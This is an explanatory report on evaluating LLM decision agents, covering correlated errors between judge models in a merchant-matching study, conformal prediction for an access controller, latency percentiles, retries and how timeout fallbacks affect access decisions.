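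Evidence conflicts on whether choosing models from different developers helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tests small models on rough numerical estimates, finds no clear difference between models of the same family and others. None of the thousands of mixed teams it compares was significantly better than the best team built from a single model.

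In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) measured the errors that two models, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, shared on a data-quality task. Each model received a garbled description from a card payment and had to choose the right merchant from about 20 candidates or answer that none matched. The models judged 2,000 descriptions that experts had labelled. The system kept an answer only when both models agreed and sent the rest to review.

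Muse and Gemma agreed on 1,633 descriptions, and 96.9% of the agreed answers were right. They were wrong in 5 of the 938 cases where both chose the same merchant, and in 46 of the 695 where both answered that no merchant matched. At the same settings, among the 1,304 descriptions that had a match, Muse wrongly answered that there was none 88 times and Gemma 69 times. If these errors were independent, both models would have made them on the same description about 88 × 69 / 1,304 ≈ 5 times. The actual overlap was nearly ten times as large, perhaps because some descriptions contain too little information for any model to identify the merchant.

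Raising the confidence threshold for merchant choices from 0.80 to 0.86 added 40 wrong "no match" labels, because the system turned any choice below the threshold into "no match". Low confidence in one merchant is not evidence that every candidate is wrong, so it is safer to send these cases to a person.

Requiring the pair to agree also reduced coverage. The pair left 367 descriptions for people, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Claude labelled the other 1,983, and 96.6% of its labels were right. The pair's accuracy was 0.3 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also used the pair because it runs on the organisation's own computers, so merchants' records stay there.

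### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For an access controller, it would work as follows:

1. The team takes 99 past requests with known right answers. For each, it computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the right answer surprised the model.
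2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. Suppose this is 0.80.
3. For a new request, the system keeps every decision with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 20%.

If the model assigns 70% to "approve", 25% to "conditional" and 5% to "deny", the set contains "approve" and "conditional", so the system sends the request to a person. If it assigns 93% to "deny", the set contains only "deny" and the system can act. In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.

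The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. Its one assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases so closely that shuffling the two together would make no difference. Domain shift breaks this assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put ranges around the scores that models give to summaries. When the ranges were calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, most settings missed the 90% coverage target. Coverage can also fall when the input stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model that answered alone, then let it read other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. A team that adds a second agent to its pipeline therefore needs to calibrate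 again.

A shift in inputs can also make the system too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026) predicts upper limits on what agent tasks will cost. When limits calibrated on short conversations were applied to long ones, they held 98.8% of the time instead of the target 90%, so the system would have turned away work that was within its budget. Adjusting the threshold after each result brought coverage back to 90.0%. This works for costs because the true cost is known as soon as the task ends, but the right answer to an access request may emerge only months later in an audit, or never.

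*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and achieves better coverage than the standard method on exam questions from unfamiliar subjects. This could help with new kinds of requests, but not after a policy change, because the most similar old cases would be labeled with the old policy's answers.

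Even when inputs don't shift, the coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. If a tenth of requests are forbidden, the sets could miss the right answer on all of them and still reach 90% coverage. A team that cares most about wrongful approvals should check coverage on forbidden requests separately.

### How long decisions take

Reported delays range from a tenth of a second to about two minutes. The data-space agent and the access controller are the systems described in the earlier sections.

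| System and task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Yadav: one moderation decision | about 0.1 s |
| Huang and colleagues: one merchant match, four models | medians from 14 to 35 s |
| Al Mandalawi and colleagues: one access decision | median "under one minute" |
| Grunewald and colleagues: obtain a dataset | median 57 s |
| The same, plus a plot | median 76 s |
| The same, plus training a model | median 90 s |
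| All three steps | median 123 s |

The figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Only the data-space agent's 57-second time mainly reflects finding data and negotiating access to it, because the longer times include training a model or drawing a plot. The access controller paper gives no exact median decision time in its abstract or results. The controller's log records the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of decisions finish, but the paper does not report it.

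The slowest requests matter most for meeting a deadline, but the median doesn't show how slow they are. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) measures several kinds of agents and finds 95th-percentile latencies up to 6.6 times the median. The main cause was agents that kept calling models and tools without making progress. If the data-space agent had a ratio of 6.6, one request in 20 would take more than six minutes.

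*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) reports median and 95th-percentile latencies for the stages of a system that finds and scores research papers. Interpreting the request had a median of 6.4 seconds and a 95th percentile of 23.6 seconds, and writing search queries had a median of 15.4 seconds and a 95th percentile of 47.1 seconds. Each of these two stages had only 14 measurements, so its 95th percentile is its slowest run. Scoring a paper, with 44 measurements, had a median of 22.0 seconds and a 95th percentile of 48.7 seconds.

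A change that speeds up typical cases may help the slowest ones less. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an offline test of an alarm-handling agent on 1,500 alarms. Letting the main agent call tools directly, instead of through a second agent, cut median latency by 62% but 99th-percentile latency by only 30%. The paper gives only relative times, so readers can't tell whether the agent takes seconds or minutes.

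Much of the delay comes from outside the model's own computation. Under the heaviest load in the XPerf tests, requests spent up to 69% of their time waiting in a queue. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributes 13% to 48% of total time to tools, some of which occasionally took far longer than usual. Response times for hosted models also vary from day to day. In a five-day test, *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that delays varied so much that larger models sometimes answered faster than smaller ones. OpenAI's priority service reduced both the delay and its variation.

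### What extra checks cost in time

Three sequential runs take about three times as long as one. Running them in parallel saves time, but the result of the vote isn't available until the slowest run finishes. The chance that all three finish within the median time for a single run is 0.5³, or 12.5%. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which gives 4.96 on average instead of 3.5 for one die. A system can stop once two runs agree, since the third can't change a yes-or-no vote, but then it can't record whether the third run would have disagreed.

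Early stopping does not always save time. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) tests a debate between agents that ends once the evidence for one answer is strong enough. On school mathematics problems, the debate took a median of 12.1 seconds, compared with 42.2 for the baseline. On a broad set of exam questions, it took 116.1 seconds, compared with 52.5 for the baseline, because 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds.

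Huang and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with medium or high effort in five tests on three models. Higher effort took 1.8 to 5.0 times as long and did not clearly improve merchant matching. That result may not hold for policies with many exceptions, which give the model more to reason through. Batch-invariant kernels, which make repeated runs identical, also slow the model down.

### How delays add up

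Suppose that each model or tool call has a 1% chance of exceeding its time limit, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* calls does so is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If an agent makes ten calls in sequence and each independently exceeds its time limit 1% of the time, the chance that at least one call is late is 9.6%. If each call is late 5% of the time, the chance is 40%. The agent can miss its own limit this often if a single late call is enough to stop it.

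Retrying a late call once would reduce the overall rate from 9.6% to about 0.1% if the second attempt were independent of the first. The attempts are not independent during a traffic peak, because the retry joins the same queue and makes it longer. One limit for the whole decision often causes fewer timeouts than a limit on each call, since a fast call can make up for a slow one.

### When a timeout decides

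A system's response to a timeout is itself a decision. Al Mandalawi and colleagues' controller denies requests that time out. If 9.6% of 900 legitimate requests time out, about 86 of them would be denied for a reason unrelated to the policy.

Timeouts also make decisions inconsistent, even with a pinned model and greedy decoding. The same request could be approved when traffic is light and denied when it is heavy, even if the model would have written the same text both times. Complicated requests take more steps, so legitimate users with unusual needs would probably get more of these denials.

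If requests are approved by default when the agent times out, a requester could attach long documents to slow it down and get approved without a judgement. A third option is to leave the case pending until a person decides, which avoids a false answer but adds the reviewer's delay. Teams should count timeouts by type of request, whichever fallback they choose.

The right time limit depends on what is waiting for the answer. An overnight check of a customer file can take minutes per record if enough checks run in parallel. At 14 seconds each, a million records would take 162 days one at a time, but less than two days with 100 running at once. An analyst who would otherwise wait until the next day for a data steward can also wait a few minutes for an access decision. A card payment or a live chat message needs an immediate answer, so a rule or a fast model has to decide, and a slower agent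 can review the decision afterwards if it is reversible.

### Measuring all three together

Few of these studies report accuracy, uncertainty and delay for the same decisions. Huang and colleagues come closest, reporting accuracy, confidence thresholds and median times for the same 2,000 descriptions. Yadav reports accuracy and calibration in detail but only a typical time per call. Grunewald and colleagues report success rates and median times but no confidence scores, and the alarm study reports accuracy and relative delays.

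Separate averages for accuracy and latency don't show whether slow decisions are also more likely to be wrong. Hathidara's results and the XPerf measurements suggest that they often are, because failing agents tend to keep going. If the same holds for policy and data-quality agents, elapsed time can serve as a warning sign without extra work, and handing long runs to a person would lose few correct decisions. If slow cases are just complicated and the agent usually gets them right, a short time limit would discard correct answers. A team can check by recording the decision, confidence score and elapsed time for each labelled test case, letting slow runs finish, and comparing accuracy on the slowest tenth with accuracy on the rest.
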